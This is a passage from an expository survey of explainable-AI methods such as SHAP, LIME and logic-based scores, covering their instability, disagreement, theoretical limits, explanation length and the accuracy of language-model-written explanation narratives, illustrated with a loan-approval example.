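Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. An analyst trains about 25 models with different random seeds, averages the absolute SHAP values and reports a tie between any two features whose averages do not differ by a statistically significant amount. The bank can keep using its original model. For the two loan formulas above, the missed payment and the high debt both average 0.125, so the analyst would report them as tied.

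On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced how often correlated features changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. Features with close contributions require many more models, roughly 2.71·(σ/Δ)², where Δ is the true gap between the two contributions and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. In a breast cancer data set, two measurements of tumour size changed order 48% of the time with single models and still did so 29.8% of the time with averages over 25. By the formula, that pair would require about 120 models. Such pairs are the reason to report ties instead of forcing an order.

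Another drawback of averaging is that the averaged list describes the training procedure, not the model that refused the applicant. The paper suggests that a lender could tell a customer that income and the debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main reasons. If the lender's model ignores one of them, that statement is false. A lender that must explain a decision should start with the list for the model it used. The average can then show that an equally good model might have given another reason, which is a good argument for simplifying the model or merging the two features.

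Others average contributions over different kinds of model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) combines the contributions from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network. If a feature's contribution is positive in one model and negative in another, the average moves towards zero. A reader then can't tell whether the feature had opposite effects in different models or little effect in any of them. Showing the range of contributions next to the average would make this clear, but the explanation would be longer.

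### Switching the explanation method

Krishna and colleagues coined the term *disagreement problem* for conflicts between explanation methods applied to the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that they compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. According to Patel's summary of the same work, practitioners settle such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

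Low agreement doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong, because they often calculate different things. The loan model has a striking example in the applicant with no missed payment, low debt and a longer time in the job:

| Method | No missed payment | Low debt | Longer job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all eight cases as background | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.10 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
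| LIME, all cases weighted equally | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

Ranked by size, the contributions from SHAP and LIME at σ = 1 are in the same order, a rank correlation of 1. LIME with equal weights reverses that order, so its rank correlation with each of the other two is −1. The name of the method is therefore less informative than its settings. All three rows are calculated correctly. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests explanations of flood detection in radar images, also counts differences between the settings of a single method as part of the disagreement problem.

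*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. For example, one analyst may have explained the bank's risk score and the other its decision. The paper then recommends comparing how the methods treat absent features. If everything matches and the order of the features still changes from run to run, the method is unstable.

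*GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which the methods agree. It traces their disagreements to how they replace absent features and how they treat interactions. In the loan model, the only interaction is between missed payments and debt. Among low-debt applicants the risk is 0.1 + 0.2·C, so if an analyst restricts the data to them, both LIME and SHAP give the missed payment a contribution of zero. Grouping inputs can't remove every disagreement, because marginal and conditional replacement may give correlated features different contributions even when a model has no interactions. The agreement also applies only within the group, which excludes the high-debt applicant in our example.

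### Making LIME steadier

Using more perturbations reduces LIME's noise by bringing the coefficients closer to their long-run values. Halving the noise takes about four times as many perturbations, which adds little computing time for a small table but a lot for a large image model. More perturbations still can't give a stable order to features whose long-run values are equal.

Another remedy is to remove the randomness. Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same list every time, but this only hides the noise, because another equally valid seed could give a different list. A fixed, well-spread set of perturbations is better. The LIME calculations for the loan model had no sampling noise because they used all eight cases, but their results still depended on the kernel width.

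An analyst can also measure the instability and report it. Ten reruns are enough to compute an index such as the one Yaacov and colleagues used, and a low value is a good reason to collect more samples or withhold the list. The index can't correct the list, and it detects only the kind of change the analyst tested for, so a list that is identical in ten reruns may still change when the bank retrains its model.

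To cover more kinds of change, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an Explanation Reliability Index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* It tests explanations against small input noise, redundant features, model updates and gradual shifts in the data. The score for each is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. If Δ is an ordinary distance, the score depends on the units. When the contributions to a risk change by 0.05, the score is 0.95, but if the bank expresses the same risk in percentage points, the change is 5 and the score is 0.17. Comparing such scores therefore requires contributions on a common scale.

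Two of the top scorers in Sengupta and colleagues' tests were statistical measures of how strongly each feature is related to the output across the whole data set. These measures don't describe individual cases, and Sengupta and colleagues include them only as reference points. Their high scores show that a method can do well on any stability index without using any information about the applicant. Patel makes the same point with an imaginary method that would be perfectly stable because it returns the same numbers for everyone. For this reason, Sengupta and colleagues offer their index as a supplement to tests of faithfulness.

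LIME can make a milder version of this mistake. Zhang and colleagues used artificial data in which a decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and three of the eight features determined the outcome within each region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features the tree used to divide the inputs and missed those that determined the outcome within the region. Averaging more runs would have made those lists more consistent but would not have corrected them. When the researchers tried perturbations a tenth as far from the input in one region, LIME found the correct features there.

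## What a contribution does and does not tell the reader

Readers can misunderstand a contribution list even when it is exactly calculated and reproducible. They may infer, sometimes wrongly, that changing a feature with a large contribution would change the result, that a positive contribution means more of the feature would raise the score, or that a contribution of zero means the feature doesn't matter.

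### Large and positive contributions

SHAP gives the refused applicant's short time in the job a contribution of 0.10, about a fifth of the gap between this applicant's risk and the average. With a longer time in the job, the risk would be 0.60 and the bank would still refuse, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the contribution that staying longer would get the loan. This mistake is easy to avoid by explaining the decision instead of the score. The short time in the job then has a contribution of 0, and only the missed payment and the high debt contribute, either of which the applicant could change to get the loan.

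However, explaining the decision doesn't always help. Suppose an applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a short job gets the loan. The bank refuses 25% of applicants, so SHAP starts from 0.25 and gives the missed payment +0.125 towards refusal, the low debt −0.375 and the short job 0. Yet without the missed payment, this applicant would have had the same risk, 0.3, and the same decision. The contribution is positive because the bank refuses half of all applicants with a missed payment. The bank could fairly tell this applicant that it granted the loan despite the missed payment, but not that clearing it would have lowered the risk.

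The sign can also mislead when a feature has a range of values. Suppose a model lowers the risk by 0.01 for each extra £1,000 of income, and the average income is £30,000. An applicant who earns £20,000 gets a contribution of +0.10 for income, although more income would lower the risk. The contribution is positive because the applicant earns less than average. A reader who wants to infer the direction of the effect must therefore know whether the applicant's value is above or below average, and even then the inference is safe only if the effect is roughly linear.

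A contribution of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. In the same model, someone who earns exactly £30,000 gets a contribution of 0 for income, however heavily the model relies on income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) identifies this mistake in a published study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials. In that study, Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival.

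### A zero for the only feature that matters

Létoffé and colleagues give a more striking example, a model with two yes/no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the output of 1 in the last row. Changing x₁ alone would raise the output to 1.5, while changing x₂ alone would leave it at 1. But SHAP gives x₁ a contribution of 0 and x₂ a contribution of 0.25.

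The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if we know only that x₁ = 1, and to 1.25 if we know only that x₂ = 1. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, while learning it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These two effects average to 0, which is the contribution of x₁. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 0.5 and learning it second leaves the average unchanged, so the contribution of x₂ is 0.25.

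The critics state their objection in terms of abductive explanations, the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set. In this example, x₁ = 1 guarantees the output by itself, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found classifiers whose exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that such classifiers exist for any number of features above two or three. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases in models with continuous outputs, so the problem doesn't come from treating class labels as numbers.

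These examples are artificial. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) explain that they shift the averages by choosing the outputs for inputs that have no bearing on the prediction. In the two-feature model, x₁ gets exactly zero only because the output at (0, 0) is −0.5. If that output were 0, x₁ would get −0.06, and if it were −1, x₁ would get +0.06. The wrong ranking depends less on the exact value, because x₂ has the larger contribution whenever the output at (0, 0) is below 0.5. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) challenges defenders of Shapley values to identify the families of models for which these values provably don't mislead. Weighted sums would not qualify, as the applicant with an average income shows.

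The best reply to the critics is that SHAP explains the difference between a prediction and the average. For that applicant, an average income does nothing to explain an unusual risk. In the two-feature model, the output is 0.25 above average. Knowing that x₂ = 1 is a reason to expect a high output, while knowing that x₁ = 1 can raise or lower the output we expect, depending on what else we know. Giving x₂ all the credit is a defensible way to explain why the output is above average, but a bad way to explain what keeps it at 1.

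Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance. Their results therefore prove that SHAP and relevance measure different things, and a reader who knows this need not be misled. But they did not invent the idea they criticize, that a zero means no importance. They trace it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and calling SHAP values "feature importance" encourages it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that Shapley values are not a natural fit for what people want from explanations.

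Some defenders of SHAP argue from experience instead. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence that cites SHAP's role in discoveries reported in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. In the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, the author defends imperfect methods because, in their experience, different ones usually give a coherent picture of the same model, but concedes that this evidence is anecdotal. Neither defence addresses how a reader should interpret a contribution of zero.

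### Scores based on guarantees

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value assigned to each set of features. In Létoffé and colleagues' version, a set is worth 1 if fixing its features at the applicant's values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva and colleagues compare this to measuring power in a vote, where a voter matters by turning a losing coalition into a winning one. If the features are fixed one at a time, a feature's corrected score is the share of all possible orders in which fixing that feature completes the guarantee.

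The refused applicant's missed payment and high debt together guarantee a refusal. Whichever is added second completes the guarantee, so each gets half the credit.

| Prediction explained | SHAP | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model, output of 1 at (1, 1) | x₁ 0, x₂ 0.25 | x₁ 1, x₂ 0 |
| Refusal: missed payment, high debt, short job | 0.375, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Loan granted: missed payment, low debt, short job | 0.125, −0.375, 0 (towards refusal) | 0, 1, 0 |

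The corrected scores are zero for irrelevant features and above zero for relevant ones, and they don't depend on the numbers used to represent the classes. But unlike SHAP values, they are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the result. In the last row of the table, the missed payment disappears, though the successful applicant might like to know that it counted against them.

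When the output is a number, the analyst must also choose a tolerance, which is how far the output can move before it counts as different. For the refused applicant's risk of 0.80, a tolerance of 0.1 means that all three features are needed to guarantee an output within that range, so each gets a score of one third. With a tolerance of 0.25, the missed payment and the high debt are enough, and the short job's score drops to zero.

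Checking a guarantee for a complex model can take too long, so Marques-Silva and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, checks it against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if no sampled input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction. The scores therefore depend on the sample. Suppose the sample contained nobody with a missed payment and low debt. Everyone with a missed payment would then also have high debt and be refused, so the missed payment alone would pass as a guarantee and score 1, and high debt would score 0.

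Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using 50 predictions from each of the ten tabular data sets and 20 from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to the top five, halving the weight at each step. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods' rankings. The table gives their mean overlaps, as a range where ranking SHAP's contributions by signed value and by size gave different results. The last column gives our estimate of the overlap between random rankings, ignoring ties.

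| Data set | Features | Mean overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect4 | 42 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17–0.43 | 0.01 |
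| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.002 |

The rankings agree well on iris and mux6, and better than chance on every data set except MNIST, so "no correlation" is too strong. But they disagree badly on most of the larger data sets, where readers of the two rankings would often see different main reasons for a prediction. The comparison can't show which ranking is wrong, because the two methods measure different things and nuSHAP's results depend on its sample.

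The same researchers have since criticised the corrected scores as too coarse. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) point out that two sets of features both get a worth of 0 if neither guarantees the prediction, even if fixing one leaves far fewer ways to change that prediction. Their new AxFi scores measure how many of the smallest prediction-changing alterations each feature rules out when held fixed.

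One comparison covered AxFi, SHAP and an older logic-based score that measures how often a feature occurs in abductive explanations. On data about reoffending, the two logic-based scores often disagreed about the top features, much as each disagreed with SHAP. Requiring a score to respect relevance determines which features get zero, but not how to rank the rest. The logic-based scores can also be slow. For boosted trees on one data set about vehicles, they took 433 and 493 seconds per prediction, while SHAP took about a millisecond.

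### Credit for parts of the model that did not apply

The critique so far comes mainly from one group, but Amoukou and Brunel reach a similar conclusion without using abductive explanations. They consider a model that outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. All the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1.

For an input with x₆ below zero, small changes to x₃ and x₄ have no effect. They still get contributions, because each joins before x₆ in half of the joining orders, when the model could still use it. Averaged over all the orders, x₁ gets three-quarters of its value and x₃ gets a quarter. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.9, x₁ gets 0.15 and x₃ gets 0.225, although the model used x₁ and ignored x₃.

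Amoukou and Brunel tested several methods on this model and two more complicated ones. They counted how many of the features in the active part of the model appeared at the top of each method's list, leaving out the switches.

| Method | Switch between sums | With non-linear terms | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| One global ranking for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
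| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

R-LOCO, their own method, groups inputs for which removing each feature reduces the model's accuracy by a similar amount, then reports the average reduction within the group. Its explanations therefore describe a group of similar cases more than they describe an individual applicant.

SHAP's results look too low, at least for the first model. Given the contributions worked out above, exact Shapley values should find about 80% of the active features, not 41%, so something else in the experiment must have lowered the score. The proof that SHAP gives credit to inactive features is sound, but these percentages are weak evidence of how often that would mislead a reader.

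The switch is an interaction, and an ordinary contribution list has no entry for interactions. SHAP would give the refused applicant the same list if the model were additive, with a missed payment and high debt each adding 0.375 to the risk. Clearing both would lower the risk by 0.75 in that additive model, but it lowers the risk by only 0.5 in the bank's model, the same as clearing one.

TreeExplainer's interaction values distinguish the two. For features i and j, the interaction value is a weighted average of

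v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over every set S of the other features. This measures how much more the two features add together than separately. For the missed payment and the high debt, S can be empty or contain only the short job. The formula gives 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.325 = 0.125 in the first case and 0.80 − 0.55 − 0.55 + 0.425 = 0.125 in the second. That is the pair's entry in the extended list, where each of the two features also has 0.125 of its own. In the additive model, the pair would get 0.

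A careful reader can use the extended list to predict the effect of a change. Half of all applicants have a missed payment and half have high debt, so changing one of these features reverses the sign of every entry that includes it. Clearing the missed payment changes its own entry and the pair's entry from 0.125 to -0.125, which lowers the risk by 0.5. Clearing the high debt as well makes the debt's own entry negative and the pair's entry positive again, so the total fall is still 0.5. Both predictions are correct. Few applicants would manage this arithmetic, and it gets harder when the averages are not one half or when three features interact.

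### Why the list cannot reveal what happens nearby

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general limit. They ask whether a reader can tell from a feature's contribution how the model would respond if that feature changed slightly, for example whether the output would rise or fall. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, a property called local accuracy in SHAP. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

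The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some background data outside the small range the reader is asking about. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but weighted sums don't. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan model because its features can only be 0 or 1.

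When the conditions hold, no rule for interpreting the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing, meaning that a rule's guaranteed rate of correct detections can't exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms.

A model with income as its only feature shows why. Income's SHAP value is then the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two such models both give an applicant a risk of 0.5 and both have an average of 0.4. Near the applicant's income, the risk rises with income in one model and falls in the other, but the models also differ at distant incomes in a way that keeps their averages equal. Income gets a contribution of 0.1 in both, so nobody could tell from that number which model the bank was using. The proof extends this idea to any number of features by constructing, for any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution, a model that has both.

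This is a statement about the worst case, and the models that banks train may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs in models that aren't contrived. The first uses very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For an input at x = 1 and a suitable baseline, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs in a quarter to a half of cases.

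They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image sets, and explained 20 predictions from each network. In one task, they used a feature's contribution to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. In the other, they used the size of the contribution to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the correct answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On tables, LIME sometimes did much better, as did two methods based on the model's gradient (its rate of change at the input). On images, every method was close to guessing.

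The first task may be unfair to SHAP, because the researchers used only the contribution and not the feature's value. As the income example showed, even in a weighted sum, a contribution measured from the average has the opposite sign to the feature's weight for everyone below average. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse in their tests with average values as the baseline than with the lowest values. Every input is at or above the lowest values, so with that baseline a positive contribution in a weighted sum does mean that the output rises with the feature. A reader who knew the applicant's values and the averages might have done better than these tests suggest, although the theorem still rules out any guarantee.

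Anyone who can query the model can find out more reliably by changing the feature and seeing what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether moving one feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing joint changes to ten features takes roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%, and the trials needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

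For the refused applicant, three queries are enough to test each change on its own. Clearing either the missed payment or the high debt lowers the risk to 0.3 and gets the loan, while a longer time in the job lowers it only to 0.6. SHAP needs the value of all eight sets of features, and its contributions show less clearly which change would get the loan.

### Why useful advice sometimes has to change suddenly

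An applicant often wants *recourse*, a change within their power that would get a better result. A contribution list can serve as advice if the applicant reads a positive number as a reason to increase a feature and a negative number as a reason to reduce it. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method can always give workable advice of this kind and also be *robust*, meaning that its numbers never jump when the input changes slightly.

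One example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a new transport card for the Dutch railways. A website accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be how much brighter the person is than the background. Suppose the site requires x² to be at least 1, and the user can change x by at most 1.

If x is 0.1, the user has to lighten the person, because reaching −1 would take a change of 1.1. If x is −0.1, the user has to darken the person. Workable advice is therefore positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1. If the advice changes smoothly between these values, it must be zero somewhere, where it gives the user no direction. Yet every user in this range can get the picture accepted, and a user whose x is exactly 0 can do so by going either way.

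The conflict doesn't arise in models such as a weighted sum, where the same direction always improves the result. But Fokkema and colleagues show that for any reasonable way of measuring what the user wants, some continuous model produces the conflict, and they give examples in which SHAP and LIME fail to provide recourse. Their theorem also covers counterfactuals, which give workable advice but can jump from one recommendation to another.

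One proposed remedy is to return several directions instead of one. The website would then suggest making the person either lighter or darker, and the bank could tell the refused applicant that either clearing the missed payment or reducing the debt would be enough. A contribution list shows the same two facts with equal numbers, so the applicant has to guess whether one change is enough or both are necessary.

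## When the list is too long to use

The loan model's list has three entries, but a SHAP list for a model with 300 features usually has about 300, which is too many to follow. LIME avoids this by limiting its list to K features, but Ribeiro and colleagues used a fixed K in their experiments and left how large it should be to later research.

### How many entries people can use

The usual limit suggested for a list is about seven items, from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument about how many items people can hold in working memory. But one item can be a group of smaller ones. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Experiments with explanations have not found a single limit.

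In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others used a model with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

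People who saw two weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none, and also made the largest errors in their own price estimates. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to that inflated price than people who didn't. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout almost removed the difference, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. A contribution list may be easier to use than these weights, because the software has already combined each weight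 with the applicant's value for that feature.

Lage and colleagues varied the length of a set of rules instead. They recruited 900 people for six experiments about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Two of the experiments compared sets of 2, 5 and 10 rules. Each extra rule added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, and people found longer sets harder to use, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, so less careful readers might have made more mistakes with the longer sets.

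A third test detected no effect from the number of features shown. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. Each person had to pick the more accurate model in ten pairs, seeing between 1 and 19 features each time. People who saw SHAP values chose correctly only 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people who saw random numbers, so the explanations may have helped too little for their length to matter.

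People tend to prefer short explanations. In a study of meeting schedules, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants preferred two reasons to three, and preferred two to four much more strongly. For image models, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites research by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most eight.

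Long lists seem to do the most harm when readers have to calculate with the entries, as they did with the apartment prices. A refused applicant who tries to add up contributions is doing the same kind of calculation, so a handful of entries is a sensible limit. A fraud analyst who only looks for something suspicious may manage many more.

### Cutting after the largest entries

The simplest way to shorten a list is to show the k largest contributions and drop the rest. Suppose the bank replaces its three-feature model with one that has 30 features, and the average risk is 0.30. For one applicant, the two largest contributions are +0.20 and −0.15, and the other 28 are +0.01 each. Adding all 30 to the average gives a risk of 0.63, so the bank refuses the loan.

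| List shown to the applicant | Largest feature | Second feature | Other 28 features | Risk implied by the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.01 each | 0.63 |
| Top two | +0.20 | −0.15 | not shown | 0.35 |
| Top two and a remainder | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.28 together | 0.63 |
| Two features that must explain the whole gap | +0.34 | −0.01 | none | 0.63 |

The top two contributions add up to only +0.05, while the 28 hidden ones add up to +0.28. An applicant who saw only the top two would work out a risk of 0.35, which is low enough for a loan. A top-three list would be little better, and because the 28 remaining contributions are equal, sampling noise could determine which one appeared third.

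Adding one line for the remainder makes the shortened list sum to the score. In this case it also shows that the remainder is the largest item, a warning that the two named features don't explain the score. Any shortened list meant to account for a score should include this line.

Another check is *coverage*, the share of the total absolute contribution that comes from the features shown. In a clinical system called *NEURON* (2026), written explanations covered 94% of the total over 30 runs. The top two features in our example cover 56%, and reaching 94% would take 27 of the 30 entries. A list with high coverage can still add up to the wrong total. If the contributions are +0.46, −0.45 and nine of −0.01, the top two cover 91% and add up to +0.01, but the full list adds up to −0.08. An applicant who saw only the short list would think their risk was above average when it was below.

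When LIME limits its surrogate to K features, it refits their coefficients to match the model as closely as possible without the others. In the three-feature loan model at σ = 1, dropping the short job leaves the coefficients of the missed payment and the high debt unchanged at 0.37 each, because LIME perturbs the features independently. The average effect of the short job moves into the surrogate's constant term, which the list doesn't show. The surrogate's estimate of the refused applicant's risk falls from 0.76 to 0.71, further from the model's 0.80.

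If the features LIME drops are correlated with those it keeps, the refitted coefficients include part of the dropped features' effect. A reader may then attribute the effect of several features to one.

SHAP has no free constant to absorb the contributions of omitted features. If an analyst ran KernelSHAP's regression with only the two largest features and still required them to add up to the gap of 0.33, the regression would split the missing 0.28 equally between them, giving +0.34 and −0.01 (last row of the table). The fact that counted most in the applicant's favour would then appear to contribute almost nothing. These numbers would no longer be Shapley values for the 30-feature model.

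An analyst can also set every contribution below some threshold to zero, so that the length of the list varies by case. An applicant with one dominant reason gets one entry, while another applicant gets six. A threshold of 0.02 would delete the same 28 features as the top-two list and be just as misleading.

Contributions that are too small to trust one by one can still be reliable as a total. This weakens the best argument for a threshold, which is that very small contributions may be sampling noise. If each of the 28 has an independent error of about 0.01, none is clearly different from zero, but their sum of 0.28 has an error of only about 0.05, so the group clearly raised the risk.

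### Grouping related features

Suppose the 28 small features record whether the applicant paid on time in each of 28 months. The bank could combine them into one entry, "payment record: +0.28", which would be the largest on the list. The list would then have three entries, add up to the right total, and include a reason that the top-two list left out. Grouping also helps with unstable rankings. In the simulated loan applications described earlier, when the main reason changed, it most often switched between salary and bonus. Combining the two into a single income entry would prevent that switch.

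However, the ranking depends on how the analyst groups the features. If the analyst splits the payment record into two 14-month periods, it becomes two entries of +0.14, and both rank below the other two features. A lender could choose groups that push an embarrassing reason down the list. Grouping can also hide contributions that offset each other. If the bank put the +0.20 and the −0.15 together under "finances", the applicant would see only +0.05.

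An analyst can calculate a group's contribution by adding up the SHAP values of its members, or by treating the group as one feature from the start, which takes fewer evaluations. The results are the same if interactions never involve more than two features, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a model refuses a loan only when three facts hold together, and the baseline has none of them. SHAP gives each fact a third of the credit, so two of them add up to two-thirds. If the analyst treats those two as one feature, the pair gets only half.

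For text, the natural groups are phrases or sentences. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people choose the groups before KernelSHAP runs. In its example, a language model decides whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. With whole sentences as groups, the two relevant sentences got the largest contributions, but it was unclear which words in them mattered. The user then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", which made the list longer but raised its fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. The score is based on how fast the answer changes as the tool removes or restores the top-ranked text.

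Boyle and colleagues also had ten people make explanations with the tool. Four experts compared these with the output of two automatic methods and preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time. This is weak evidence, because only four experts judged the explanations and they rated how helpful the explanations seemed, not whether they led to better decisions.

The reader has to learn what each named group covers. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, each new concept added about six seconds to response time, far more than an extra rule did. People were also slower when the explanation defined a concept separately instead of spelling it out where it was used. Familiar groups such as "income" are therefore better than invented ones such as "financial resilience factor".

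### Having a language model write the explanation

Many researchers now use language models to turn SHAP values into a few paragraphs of prose. Usually, other software shortens the list first by picking the top three or four features, and the language model then only has to state them correctly and readably.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately five language models do this. One of their four data sets was German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s. For each of 100 refused applicants, they gave the language models the applicant's details, the averages for accepted applicants and the three largest SHAP values. They checked whether the text correctly stated each feature's value, the direction of its effect and the order of importance.

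| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

The direction errors are the most serious for an applicant. In 86% of them, across all four data sets, the language model presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the bad decision. In German Credit, having no checking account or a "critical" credit history often lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described such facts correctly, presumably because they sound bad. An applicant who believed its letter might try to fix something that had helped. The stronger models made this mistake far less often, so a lender has good reason to pay for one.

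Some errors arose because the short list contained no reason for the decision. For a third of the students in another data set, all three top features lowered the predicted risk of failing, yet the students still had to take remedial classes. The researchers had set the cut-off at a risk of 0.1, so a student could be well below the average risk and still be above the cut-off. Two of the language models invented reasons, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. A program could prevent this by checking that the list contains at least one adverse feature before requesting an explanation.

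In German Credit, GPT-4o mini correctly identified the most important feature in 90% of cases for men and 65% for women. It tended to name the checking account whatever the SHAP values were, which was wrong more often for women. Claude Sonnet 4.6's factual errors did not differ significantly between groups, but it used the space in its letters unequally. When it was given the race of rejected law school applicants, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants and 12% of those to white applicants included a statement that race or gender had played no part. Because the letters were limited to 250 words, this disclaimer left less room for the applicant's other details.

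Checking the text against the SHAP values removes most errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations by a DeepSeek model, each covering four features, and found errors in 31. They had picked this batch because it was the worst of four. In their system, a language model extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the text, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The language model then rewrites any text that fails. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three explanations still had errors after two rounds of revision.

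Asking the same language model to also improve the flow of the text undid much of this gain and left 25 to 28 faulty explanations. The model then sometimes recommended grouping all the favourable facts, which broke the order of importance, or changing a surprising effect to a more plausible one. Longer lists were also harder to describe. With eight features instead of four, the rank accuracy of the first drafts fell from about 0.91 to 0.75, although revision raised it to 0.94.

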